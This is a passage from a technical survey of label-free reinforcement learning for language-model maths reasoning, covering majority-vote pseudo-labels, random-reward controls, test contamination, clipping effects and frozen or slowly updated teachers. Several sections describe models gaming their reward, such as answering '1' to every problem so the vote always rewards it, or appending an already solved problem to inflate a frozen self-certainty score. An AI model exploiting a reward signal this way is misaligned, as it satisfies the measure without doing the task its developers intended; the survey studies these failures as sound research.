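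An unchanged update direction doesn't guarantee successful training either. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when 30% of questions had flipped rewards. Wilson and colleagues found that random flips left the update direction unchanged on the instruction-tuned version of that model. They flipped rewards for individual responses rather than whole questions, but the average direction should stay the same in both cases. Gupta and Joshi also cite losses of up to 30.7 points from random flips under a fixed training budget and a KL penalty.

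Majority voting doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its errors depend on the prompt and the response, so they are systematic by Egashira and colleagues' definition, but at the start they don't all push the model in the same direction. They can begin to do so during training, as when a model learns to answer "1" to every problem, a trigger that the vote always rewards.

### How little a wrong label affects its own prompt

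Wilson and colleagues slightly changed the parameters of Qwen3-1.7B-Base along the gradients of single prompts. A prompt's own gradient changed the model's output on that prompt less than twice as much as a different prompt's gradient did. In a batch of 64 or more prompts, a prompt's own gradient therefore accounted for less than 1% of the change in the output. In a batch of eight, it accounted for between 3% and 30%, depending on the model.

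Wilson and colleagues then looked at 76 prompts in Qwen3-4B-Base's first batch that had a wrong majority answer but at least one correct rollout. Judging from the gradients, the vote update would raise the expected gold reward on 82% of them.

They also measured the cosine between the batch update and each of these prompts' gold gradients. The prompt's own wrongly labelled rollouts contributed +0.007. The other prompts contributed +0.075, almost the same as the +0.074 they contributed with gold labels. The prompt's own contribution is still positive, perhaps because most of its wrong rollouts correctly earned 0 (the "lucky hit").

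### Prompts the model never solves

The comparison so far covers only 164 of the 256 prompts in that batch. Wilson and colleagues excluded every prompt whose 16 rollouts all had the same gold reward, because its gold gradient is zero and there is nothing to compare. The majority was correct on only 88 prompts (34.4% of the batch). These 88 and the 76 discussed above account for all 164 included prompts, so the model apparently failed every time on the 92 excluded prompts. The vote can still reward a wrong answer on these.

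In an appendix, Wilson and colleagues repeat the comparison with all 256 prompts. The corrected cosine is 0.985, and its interval, 0.940 to 1.073, still includes 1. But misdirection rises from 0.43 to 0.75, and the vote update grows from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the gold update. They conclude that the extra prompts make the vote update larger without changing its direction. That may be true of the average over many batches, but in this batch the angle between the vote and gold updates rises from 22° to 28°.

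Applying the formula for misdirection to the same figures shows that the part of the vote update that points in the gold direction grows from about 1.06 to 1.44 times the gold update. The additional prompts therefore pushed the model in the gold direction. All their labels were wrong, so cancelling errors can't explain this. The gradients from these prompts must have something in common with the gold update.

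One likely explanation is that wrong votes still teach the model to finish with a readable answer. At the first training step, a program could extract no final answer from a third of the model's responses, and both the vote reward and the gold reward give such responses 0. Rewarding any readable answer, right or wrong, would then teach part of what gold rewards teach. Wilson and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that vote gradients were more coherent than gold gradients on prompts with a wrong majority (0.0093 against 0.0066).

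In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only wrong labels, taken from its own earlier mistakes. On MATH-500, it finished 9 points below a model trained on correct labels and roughly level with one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than the untrained model. These labels were fixed in advance, unlike TTRL's, but the result still suggests that a model learns little from its own mistakes beyond the format.

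Mixing in correct labels reduced the damage from wrong ones but did not remove it. Zhu and Kang found that average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong, and by more as the share of wrong labels increased.

### Gold training still ends ahead

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with each reward on the same sequence of problems, 256 per step. After 20 steps, single-response accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with majority-vote training and 26.2 points with gold rewards. Majority accuracy, measured by voting among 64 responses, rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with gold rewards. Majority-vote training produced most of the single-response gain that gold rewards did, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy.

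The model learned to correct some wrong votes on problems outside the training data. Of 66 difficult MATH-500 problems with a wrong majority at the start, 13 (20%) had a correct one after 20 steps. When the researchers compared two sets of samples from the same trained model, the figure was 7%, but that reflects just four changes among 55 problems, so the difference is only suggestive. Three of the 68 problems that started with a correct majority lost it.

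They describe the gap between gold and vote training as similar to the variation between repeated runs. But after 10 steps, both gold runs beat both vote runs on the difficult problems, with 1, 16 or 64 responses per problem. Gold training had no advantage in the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. Doubling the vote's batch size didn't clearly close the gap, so they conclude that misdirection at individual steps can't explain it.

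Part of the answer may be that the vote's errors persist from one step to the next. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine similarity between its errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gold updates. The total error therefore grew slightly faster than independent errors would have. Nine steps are too few to show what would happen over hundreds.

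Prompts without a correct rollout may also contribute, since training includes them but the main comparison doesn't. The vote run also became more confident in wrong majorities. The gap between its vote reward and its true accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while in the gold run it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. This is the sharpening that He and colleagues describe, and it occurred even though the vote's errors remained incoherent within each batch.

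*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar change during training when some labels are wrong. The model at first improves about equally on problems with correct and incorrect labels, but its performance on the two groups then diverges.

### What each account explains

The two accounts apply best under different conditions. The prompt-level account works well when a model trains on a single problem, as in the runs by He and colleagues, because the batch contains nothing to outweigh a wrong label. It also fits the AIME 2025 run in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, which had almost no correct votes to outweigh the wrong ones.

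The batch-level account explains improvements that the prompt-level account can't, such as TTRL's lead over its initial vote on MATH-500 and the 13 corrected majorities. Influence between problems can also do harm. Lin and colleagues' Llama model lost correct answers that had been winning the vote, which shouldn't happen if training on each prompt only reinforces that prompt's majority answer.

Neither account explains why accuracy on AIME and AMC rose when He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems whose majority answers were wrong. Cancellation requires correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones, and that run had almost no correct labels. A shared benefit, such as more readable answers, is a more likely cause.

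Wilson and colleagues make two predictions about where majority voting should fall furthest behind gold rewards, but they don't test either. The first is that this will happen when a model has a misconception that affects many problems. If the model habitually omits the negative root of a quadratic equation, for example, wrong votes on hundreds of problems will reinforce the same mistake, and using a larger batch won't weaken the effect.

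The second concerns repeated prompts. In the example with 100 prompts, the 40 random errors left about 19 units of sideways movement. A next batch of 100 new prompts would have independent errors, which would partly cancel the first batch's. But if the same prompts return with the same wrong labels, the total update stays 11° from the correct direction, however many passes the model makes. The training runs couldn't test this, because 26 steps of 256 problems used less than a quarter of the 29,000 available.

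The evidence on repetition is mixed. The AIME 2025 run supports the prediction, but He and colleagues' runs stayed stable on small, heavily repeated sets and collapsed on larger ones. New problems therefore don't protect a model indefinitely. The model can start giving the same stock answer to many of them, which makes its errors coherent. Wilson and colleagues' runs were probably too short for this to appear. They report that the vote run's entropy rose sharply after step 15, but don't analyse what followed.

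## Control experiments with random and deliberately wrong rewards

A model that improves after training on majority votes hasn't necessarily learned anything from the votes. One way to find out is to train the same model with a reward that contains no information about the right answers, and see how much it improves anyway. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also produced the headline results of TTRL and SRT. (They are a different group from the one behind *DeepSeekMath*.)

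The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. Training ran for 300 steps of GRPO on a separate set of problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty.

| Reward | Responses that earn 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Share of the gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Correct answers | 29.1 | 100% |
| Majority vote | Answers that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 | 93% |
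| Wrong labels | Answers that match a wrong majority answer | 24.1 | 83% |
| Random | Half of all responses, chosen by chance | 21.4 | 74% |
| Format | Any response with something in the answer box | 13.8 | 47% |

Majority voting beat the random reward by only 5.7 points, so the random reward, which carries no information, produced about four fifths of majority voting's gain. Unlike TTRL's labels, the majority-vote labels here stayed fixed, and they came from 64 responses by the untrained model.

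On AIME 2024, the random, wrong-label and format rewards each added about 10 points, compared with 15.3 for gold rewards. But on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, gold rewards had a clear lead, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### Llama and OLMo models

The random, wrong-label and format rewards nearly always failed outside the Qwen family. OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with gold rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved with gold rewards and majority votes, while uninformative rewards had little effect or made it worse. Llama's gains, though smaller than Qwen's, are therefore better evidence for majority voting.

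Even within the Qwen family, the random reward didn't always help. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved with every reward except the random one. This fits the failure Lv and colleagues saw in the same model when they flipped half of its rewards.

Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL's published code on ten models. The method worked consistently on the Qwen models but often produced no gain on the others. Shao and colleagues kept TTRL's original settings and did little tuning for the new models. The choice of settings may matter, since Zuo and colleagues had reported clear gains for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

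### Reasoning in code

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it predicted the output itself. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training raised the share with code to about 90% under most of the rewards and to 95.6% under the random one. With gold rewards, the share later fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

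If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, using code 95.6% of the time would have raised the score to 59.5%. This 10-point gain is a little under half the gain from the random reward.

Prompting gives more direct evidence. When Shao and colleagues made every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the untrained model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so using Python helps only a model that is already good at it.

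However, code is only part of the explanation. When responses containing Python could no longer earn a reward, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-label reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. Rewarding the model only for not repeating itself also raised its score. Wrong labels may help because many are close to the right answer, or because a response must contain a readable answer to match any label.

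### How clipping can favour likely responses

With random rewards, a response is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, whatever it contains, so the expected update should be zero. Shao and colleagues point out that this no longer holds once GRPO applies clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates.

Suppose the clipping limit is 20% and a token starts a round with a probability of 0.85. Its lower limit is 0.68, and its upper limit is 1.02, which a probability can never reach. If random updates lower the probability to 0.65, GRPO ignores rollouts that would lower it further but counts those that would raise it. If they raise it to 0.95, GRPO counts rollouts that push it in either direction, and on average these cancel out. Clipping therefore corrects large chance decreases in this token's probability, but not chance increases.

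A token that starts with a probability of 0.02 can reach both limits, so clipping limits both increases and decreases in its probability. Over many rounds, clipping favours tokens that were already likely. This helps Qwen2.5-Math because the approach it uses most often is also its most accurate.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a simple choice problem with no language model. GRPO drifted towards options that were more likely at the start, while basic REINFORCE did not. In their language-model runs with random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO but could rise or fall considerably under GRPO. SRT also uses RLOO, so this bias may matter less there.

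When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although a few runs still improved a lot. They first conjectured that clipping explained the gains and left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the abstract of their February 2026 revision they present it as the explanation.

The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on the same model and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

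They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping can't provide a useful signal. This argument is weaker than their experiment. With random rewards, the ordinary part points in a random direction each time, so it tends to cancel out, while a consistent bias adds up. Even if the random part is 17 times as large as the bias in each update, the accumulated bias typically becomes larger after about 290 updates.

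Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If $n$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, they put the expected damage at $n(G-n)/G$. With 16 rollouts, this is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or two are, so the formula doesn't favour strong models over very weak ones. The expected damage also equals the full push towards correct responses that gold rewards would have given, so random rewards provide no such push on average. Less damage could explain why a strong model loses little, but not why it improves.

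Their main example outside the Qwen family is a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on worked reasoning. Random rewards without clipping raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% before training broke down. Zuo and colleagues measured 89.6% for this model before any further training, so it may only have learned to finish its answers within a shorter length limit.

### Whether Qwen2.5 had seen the test

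Another possible explanation is that the model had memorised the test questions, and almost any training helped it recall the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing models the first 60% of each question and letting them continue. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
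|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, against 2.4% for Llama. This is hard to explain unless the questions were in Qwen's training data. This matters for TTRL because its clearest improvement over the initial vote was on MATH-500 with this model.

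Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. The answers often have many decimal places, so they gave partial credit for close answers. Gold rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its average reward exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. The small gains from uninformative rewards on five-step problems faded on ten-step ones.

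They conclude that contamination is the main reason why random rewards work on MATH-500. But long decimal calculations differ from competition problems in more ways than novelty, so the comparison doesn't isolate memorisation. Rewritten versions of the MATH-500 problems would have been a closer test. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, a result that recalling stored answers can't explain.

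Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the network. During training with wrong rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became more certain of the correct answers to MATH-500 but worse at predicting the full text. Llama became less certain of the answers and also worse at predicting the text. They traced the recall to a few middle layers, where they could raise or lower accuracy on contaminated tests by scaling particular neurons.

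However, they classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so they assumed much of what they set out to show. They also treated MinervaMath as contaminated because scores on it changed so much, yet in Wu and colleagues' test Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the wording of only one of its 272 questions. The scores probably changed for another reason, unless the model has memorised the answers but not the wording.

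### Random rewards on new problems

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that contamination alone doesn't explain the gains from random rewards. They trained saved copies of OLMo-2-7B, from different stages of its original training, on newly generated arithmetic problems. For a copy from the end of pretraining, gold rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. When the copy had been trained on 5 billion more tokens of selected, task-focused text, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points on average, from a starting accuracy of 13.5%.

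The eight runs behind that average varied widely, and the four that ended between 59.0% and 77.5% accounted for most of the gain. Across 12 copies from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, so someone who ran one copy once could conclude either that random rewards help or that they hurt.

Memorised answers can't explain gains on new problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) had already argued that existing skill at a task matters more than contamination. Mao and colleagues also trained the earlier and later copies on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When both were trained on the later copy's responses, the later copy gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. This also counts against Chen and colleagues' account, because both copies received the same mistaken rewards.

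Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a maths problem and put the answer on a marked final line, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without that instruction, no run got above 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from random tokens, so it probably learned to follow the instruction more reliably. Mao and colleagues accept that the improvement may be superficial.

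Gupta and Joshi consider it unresolved whether clipping, contamination or model strength explains the effect of random rewards. All three could contribute, and each implies that a random reward brings out something the model already had.

### Learning the answer format

Much of the early improvement in these experiments may come from learning to format answers correctly. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that a reward for format alone matched a reward for correct answers during the first 15 steps. Format learning accounted for about 85% of the improvement in that phase. The format-only run barely improved from then on, even after 100 steps.

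Shao and colleagues' figures suggest something similar. A program could extract an answer from only 78.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's original responses. If it could have extracted answers from the rest, and they had been equally accurate, the score would have been 62.6% instead of 49.4%. That gain of 13.2 points is close to the 13.8 points gained with the format reward. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the format reward also made the model use code more often.

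The prompt can also hide a model's ability. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the markup that separates the user's text from the model's, considerably lowered the untrained model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model had without the template.

Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text before each question. The untrained model then scored 68.8%, almost as much as after 300 steps of training with random rewards. Readability can't fully explain this score, because another prompt made more responses readable (93.1% against 84.1%) but the model scored only 61.6% with it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reasonably argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a good prompt.

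### Controls for a study without labels

These results suggest four controls for testing any claim that a model learns from its own outputs. The TTRL, SRT and Compute as Teacher papers include some of them. Compute as Teacher, a 2025 method, uses many samples to produce a reference answer, then scores each sample against it.

- **A random reward** measures what training does without any information about the answers. It needs several runs, because the results vary so much. The summary of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 conference ICML recommends controls of this kind. None of the three methods' main comparisons includes one.
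- **A format reward** shows how much of the gain comes from readable answers. This is also missing from all three main comparisons.
- **A second model family** guards against habits peculiar to one family. TTRL included Llama and Mistral models, and Compute as Teacher used Gemma, Qwen and Llama. SRT's main results are for Qwen models.
- **Problems newer than the model** rule out memorised answers. SRT tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, which meets this condition. TTRL's four main benchmarks are all older than Qwen2.5. Compute as Teacher used MATH-500, which is also old, and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations released after its models. Where new problems are scarce, researchers can use a model with public training data and remove any overlap, as the developers of *Olmo 3* (2025) did for their reinforcement-learning dataset.

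## Rewards from a frozen or slowly updated copy of the model

SRT's model could earn full reward by answering "1" to every problem because its own answers set the labels. An anchor, meaning a frozen or slowly updated copy of the model, breaks this link. If a frozen copy has already chosen a label $\ell(x)$ for each problem $x$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\pi(\ell(x) \mid x)\right]$$

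and a model that always answers "1" earns only the share of problems whose label is 1. If that share is 3%, its average reward is 0.03, whereas its own votes would have given it 1. The labels may still be wrong, but the model now has to give different answers to different problems to match them.

A copy of the model can also score whole responses or serve as the reference in the KL penalty. Both uses protect training much less than fixed labels do.

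### Labels stored before training

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested fixed labels on their usual model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, which introduced SRT. Before training, they took the model's majority answer to each problem, and they used these answers as labels throughout. Training was much more stable than with updated majority answers, and accuracy was similar. They conclude that updating the labels may bring little benefit and can itself cause instability.

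This counts against the idea that TTRL and SRT improve mainly because better votes become better labels. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improves on some tests with random rewards, so the two kinds of label may have performed alike partly because the model could improve without accurate labels. The comparison would be more informative on a Llama model.

Fixed labels don't always make training safe. He and colleagues also fixed the labels in the run where accuracy on three contests fell to zero. They never sampled from the model again during that run, so the reward never covered anything new it had started to write. Shafayat and colleagues kept sampling, and a new stock answer would have earned a reward of 0 on nearly every problem.

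### A teacher that slowly follows the policy

*Co-rewarding* proposes a compromise between stored labels and current votes, called Co-rewarding-II. For each problem, the policy writes eight responses and a second copy of the model, the teacher, writes eight more. The teacher's majority answer becomes the label for the policy's responses. At every step $k$, the teacher's parameters $\tilde\theta$ move slightly towards the policy's parameters $\theta$:

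$$\tilde\theta_k = \alpha_k\,\tilde\theta_{k-1} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_k$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 along a cosine curve, so each step mixes 1% of the policy into the teacher at the start and 0.01% at the end. (The formula printed in the paper ends at exactly 1, which makes little difference.) Multiplying the values of $\alpha_k$ over a 300-step run shows that the original model still makes up about 22% of the final teacher. The teacher therefore changes mostly early in the run and barely moves later, when a collapse is more likely.

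The experiments cover six models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama families. The table shows accuracy in percent after about three passes through the 14,000 English problems in DAPO.

| Model | Test | Before | Majority vote | Moving teacher | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH-500 | 72.4 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AMC | 20.9 | 50.0 | 54.4 | 61.8 |
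| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 77.8 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AMC | 21.1 | 40.8 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 39.2 | 42.8 | 49.8 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AMC | 10.5 | 17.6 | 19.7 | 25.9 |

The moving teacher beat plain voting in every row, and the table understates its advantage. Plain voting collapsed on DAPO, and at least for Qwen3-4B-Base the scores come from before the collapse. Afterwards that model scored 2.8% on MATH-500 and 1.4% on AMC. Someone without an answer key might not have stopped the run in time. (The collapsed model still scored 52.8% on CRUX, a test of reasoning about code, against 53.0% before. The damage was mostly in the boxed answers that the vote had rewarded.)

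The teacher mattered less when the training problems came from MATH. It changed MATH-500 accuracy by between −0.8 and +3.0 points across the six models, compared with plain voting. Another version of the method, which takes labels from the current policy's answers to rephrased questions, stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO. This suggests that the teacher's partial independence from the policy kept the DAPO runs stable.

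*Co-rewarding* highlights a score of 94.0% on GSM8K for Qwen3-8B-Base, well above the 87.2% from gold rewards. This is weak evidence that the method can beat training with an answer key. Before training, the model scored only 27.8% on these grade-school problems but 72.4% on the much harder MATH-500, so its GSM8K score must have depended heavily on how it presented its answers. On AMC and AIME 2024, gold rewards gave higher scores for all three models in the table.

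The paper tests only one other update speed, a frozen teacher. After training on DAPO, freezing the teacher lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 80.6% to 78.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 49.8% to 45.0% for the Llama model. After training on MATH, the drops were 1.6 and 2.8 points, respectively. Accuracy on AMC fell by 0.3 to 2.7 points. Two speeds are too few to tell whether this schedule is close to the best one.

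As expected, label accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO stayed at around 25% with a frozen teacher, rose steadily with the moving teacher, and rose briefly before falling almost to zero with plain voting.

These results are consistent with those of Shafayat and colleagues, who found little benefit in updating the labels. They compared stored labels with current votes, and the frozen teacher here also did about as well as current votes before the collapse (78.0% against 78.6% on MATH-500 for Qwen3-8B-Base), whereas the gain came from updating the labels slowly.

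### Comparing label sources in one setup

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller benefit in a more recent comparison, *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*. They trained four models for one pass through DAPO with labels from different sources. In the "self-reflection" runs, the policy summarised a response for each candidate answer, then chose between them. The scores are averages over eight tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming.

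| Model | Before | Current vote | Moving teacher | Self-reflection | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 11.9 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 18.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 17.2 | 27.0 | 27.1 | 26.7 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 27.7 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 34.6 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.8 | 23.5 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 27.4 |

Training with the moving teacher scored at most 0.7 points higher than training on votes from the current model, and 3.2 to 7.0 points lower than training with gold rewards. The teacher didn't make the results more repeatable. Over five runs of Qwen3-8B-Base with different sampling seeds, the standard deviation on a typical benchmark was 0.76 points with the teacher and 0.69 without it.

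However, this design misses most of the benefit of a slowly updated teacher, which is to prevent collapse. The researchers tested the model on 500 labelled problems every 20 steps and reported the best checkpoint, so a collapse late in the run didn't count against a method. Their learning rate was also a third of the one in *Co-rewarding*, which may have given plain voting time to reach its peak before any collapse.

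The paper's own proposal addresses a different weakness of voting, which is that a correct response may earn 1 or 0 depending on which other responses are in its group. The proposal averages the response's reward over many possible groups drawn from a pool of 32 responses. With this averaging, the moving teacher beat current voting on all four models, by 0.4 to 1.2 points. The lead is small but consistent, so the teacher's labels were probably somewhat better.

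### A frozen copy as scorer

Scoring responses with a frozen copy can have the opposite effect. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor, which trains a model to maximise self-certainty, the measure that improved a model only slightly in He and colleagues' comparison. In one experiment with 224 responses per update, Zhao, Kang and colleagues computed self-certainty with either the current policy or a frozen copy of the original model.

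The frozen scorer failed after about 100 updates. The policy had learned to solve the given problem and then append another problem that it had already solved. Responses became much longer and validation accuracy collapsed. Training with the current policy as scorer stayed stable throughout the test.

Appending the solution to an easy problem can raise a response's self-certainty because the score is an average over tokens. Suppose the frozen model's self-certainty averages 15 over a 300-token solution to a hard problem and 20 over a 300-token solution to an easy one. Appending the easy solution raises the average to 17.5 without improving the answer.

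Zhao and colleagues conclude that a score which changes with the policy prevents this kind of exploitation, but that conclusion is too strong. It isn't clear why updating the scorer would prevent it, since a policy that often appends solved problems should also become more certain of them. The updated score also fails in other experiments. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with Intuitor, and all of them improved at first and then got worse. For Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on MATH validation problems fell to zero.

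Lu and colleagues also tried basing the reward on only part of each response. When the reward was the average over the most certain tenth of the tokens, accuracy rose quickly and later fell sharply. With the least certain tenth, the model kept more of its early gain and finished at about 60% accuracy. This fits the idea that easy, predictable text makes the overall average exploitable.

Freezing protects a stored vote because the vote is a single answer per problem, and a response's wording, length or extra material can't change whether it gives that answer. A scorer, however, has to assign a number to every text the policy could write, including kinds of text that nobody checked when choosing the scorer. Training is then in effect a search for responses that the scorer overrates, and freezing the scorer leaves its errors uncorrected throughout that search.

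Gupta and Joshi make a similar distinction in their survey of reward errors. They call a wrongly given reward exploitable if the policy can trigger it often enough to reinforce the behaviour that produces it. An appended problem can trigger a wrong reward on any prompt, whereas a wrong stored label rewards one answer to one problem, so the policy would have to learn each mistake separately. In the studies they reviewed, errors of the latter kind eroded accuracy gradually or did limited damage.

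The same distinction applies to open-ended tasks in Compute as Teacher, where a frozen copy of the model writes the reference answer but a grader still has to judge how well each response matches it. The policy can learn to exploit the grader's errors.

### A fixed reference in the KL penalty

In He and colleagues' derivation, the reference in the KL penalty moves with the policy, so the majority share keeps rising towards 1. If the reference is a frozen copy instead, an answer that starts with a share of $p$ and earns a reward of 1 throughout has an optimal share of

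$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

however long training lasts.

In principle, a fixed reference keeps the model from becoming completely certain. In practice, the limit depends on $\beta$. For an answer that starts at 10%, the formula gives:

| $\beta$ | $e^{1/\beta}$ | Final share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% |
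| 0.001 | about $10^{434}$ | almost exactly 100% |

SRT and Co-rewarding-II both use a KL coefficient of 0.001, a fifth of the value that was too weak to prevent collapse in Ye and colleagues' runs. In Co-rewarding-II, the KL reference is the teacher, which is updated during training, so this very loose limit also shifts.

The formula sums the divergence over the whole response, but implementations may average it over tokens. If they don't also average the reward term, $\beta$ is effectively 1,000 times smaller for a 1,000-token response. The version of GRPO that *Co-rewarding* uses averages both terms, so their balance stays roughly the same. But GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is at most 0.5 for rewards of 0 and 1, and this weakens the penalty relative to the reward.

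To keep an answer that starts at 10% from passing 90%, $\beta$ would have to be at least 0.23, or 230 times the usual value. But a penalty that large would hold back a correct answer as much as a wrong one. Zhao and colleagues found this trade-off between stability and performance when they varied the penalty for Intuitor, and moderate values gave the best accuracy.

### The cost of old labels

A frozen labeller can't use anything the policy learns. If it labelled a problem wrongly, every pass through the data penalises the correct answer, even once the policy can find it.

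This matters most in test-time training, where the training problems are the ones the user wants solved. TTRL scored far above its initial vote on MATH-500, which a model that only learned to reproduce that vote could not have done. Wrong labels matter less on a separate training set, as long as training on them still improves the model on other problems.

When *Co-rewarding* trained models directly on the 83 AMC test questions, the slowly updated teacher produced slightly lower accuracy than plain voting. Averaged over 64 responses, accuracy was 41.6% against 44.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and 49.3% against 51.4% for Qwen3-8B-Base. However, the models trained with the teacher solved more questions at least once in those 64 attempts (88.0% against 85.5%, and 91.6% against 85.5%). The differences amount to only a few questions, but they are what one would expect if the teacher slows sharpening. Slower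 sharpening would lower accuracy somewhat when collapse isn't a danger and preserve more of the model's alternative answers.

Updating the teacher faster would give fresher labels but would also feed the policy's mistakes back into them sooner. The policy earns little reward for a stock answer until the teacher's votes favour it, so the delay makes a runaway process harder to start but doesn't rule one out. The Co-rewarding-II runs lasted at most about 330 steps of 128 problems, whereas He and colleagues' most stable voting run collapsed only after about 1,000 steps of 64. Plain voting collapsed within the length of the Co-rewarding-II runs, so the teacher clearly helped, but its stability over much longer training is untested.

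Changing the update speed doesn't help with a misconception that the original model already had, because a frozen copy shares it and a slowly updated teacher will learn nothing different from the policy. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that methods that stabilise training without outside information can delay collapse but can't correct a majority that is systematically wrong.

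## Corrections for a wrong majority

A majority vote can pick a wrong answer for two reasons. The sample may be too small to show which answer the model gives most often, or the model's most frequent answer may itself be wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* calls the first problem "finite-rollout variation" and the second "population-majority bias". Taking more samples reduces finite-rollout variation but not population-majority bias, which generally can't be detected from the votes alone.

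Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.45 and the correct answer with probability 0.35, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over answers too rare to win the vote. The correct answer then wins only by chance, and this becomes less likely as more answers are sampled (ties are split evenly in the figures).

| Responses in the vote | Chance that the correct answer wins |
|---|---|
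| 8 | 38% |
| 64 | 18% |
| 256 | 4% |
| 1,024 | 0.02% |

If the correct answer had probability 0.45 and the wrong one 0.35, the same figures would give the chance of a wrong label, and more sampling would reduce it. The votes would look the same in both cases, with about 45% for one answer and 35% for another.

The paper proves a version of this for questions with two possible answers. If the model is right with probability $\rho$, a vote among $m$ responses differs from the model's preferred answer with probability at most

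$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

At $\rho = 0.6$ the bound is 0.53 for 32 responses and 0.006 for 256. The bound has the same values at $\rho = 0.4$, but the vote then converges to the wrong answer.

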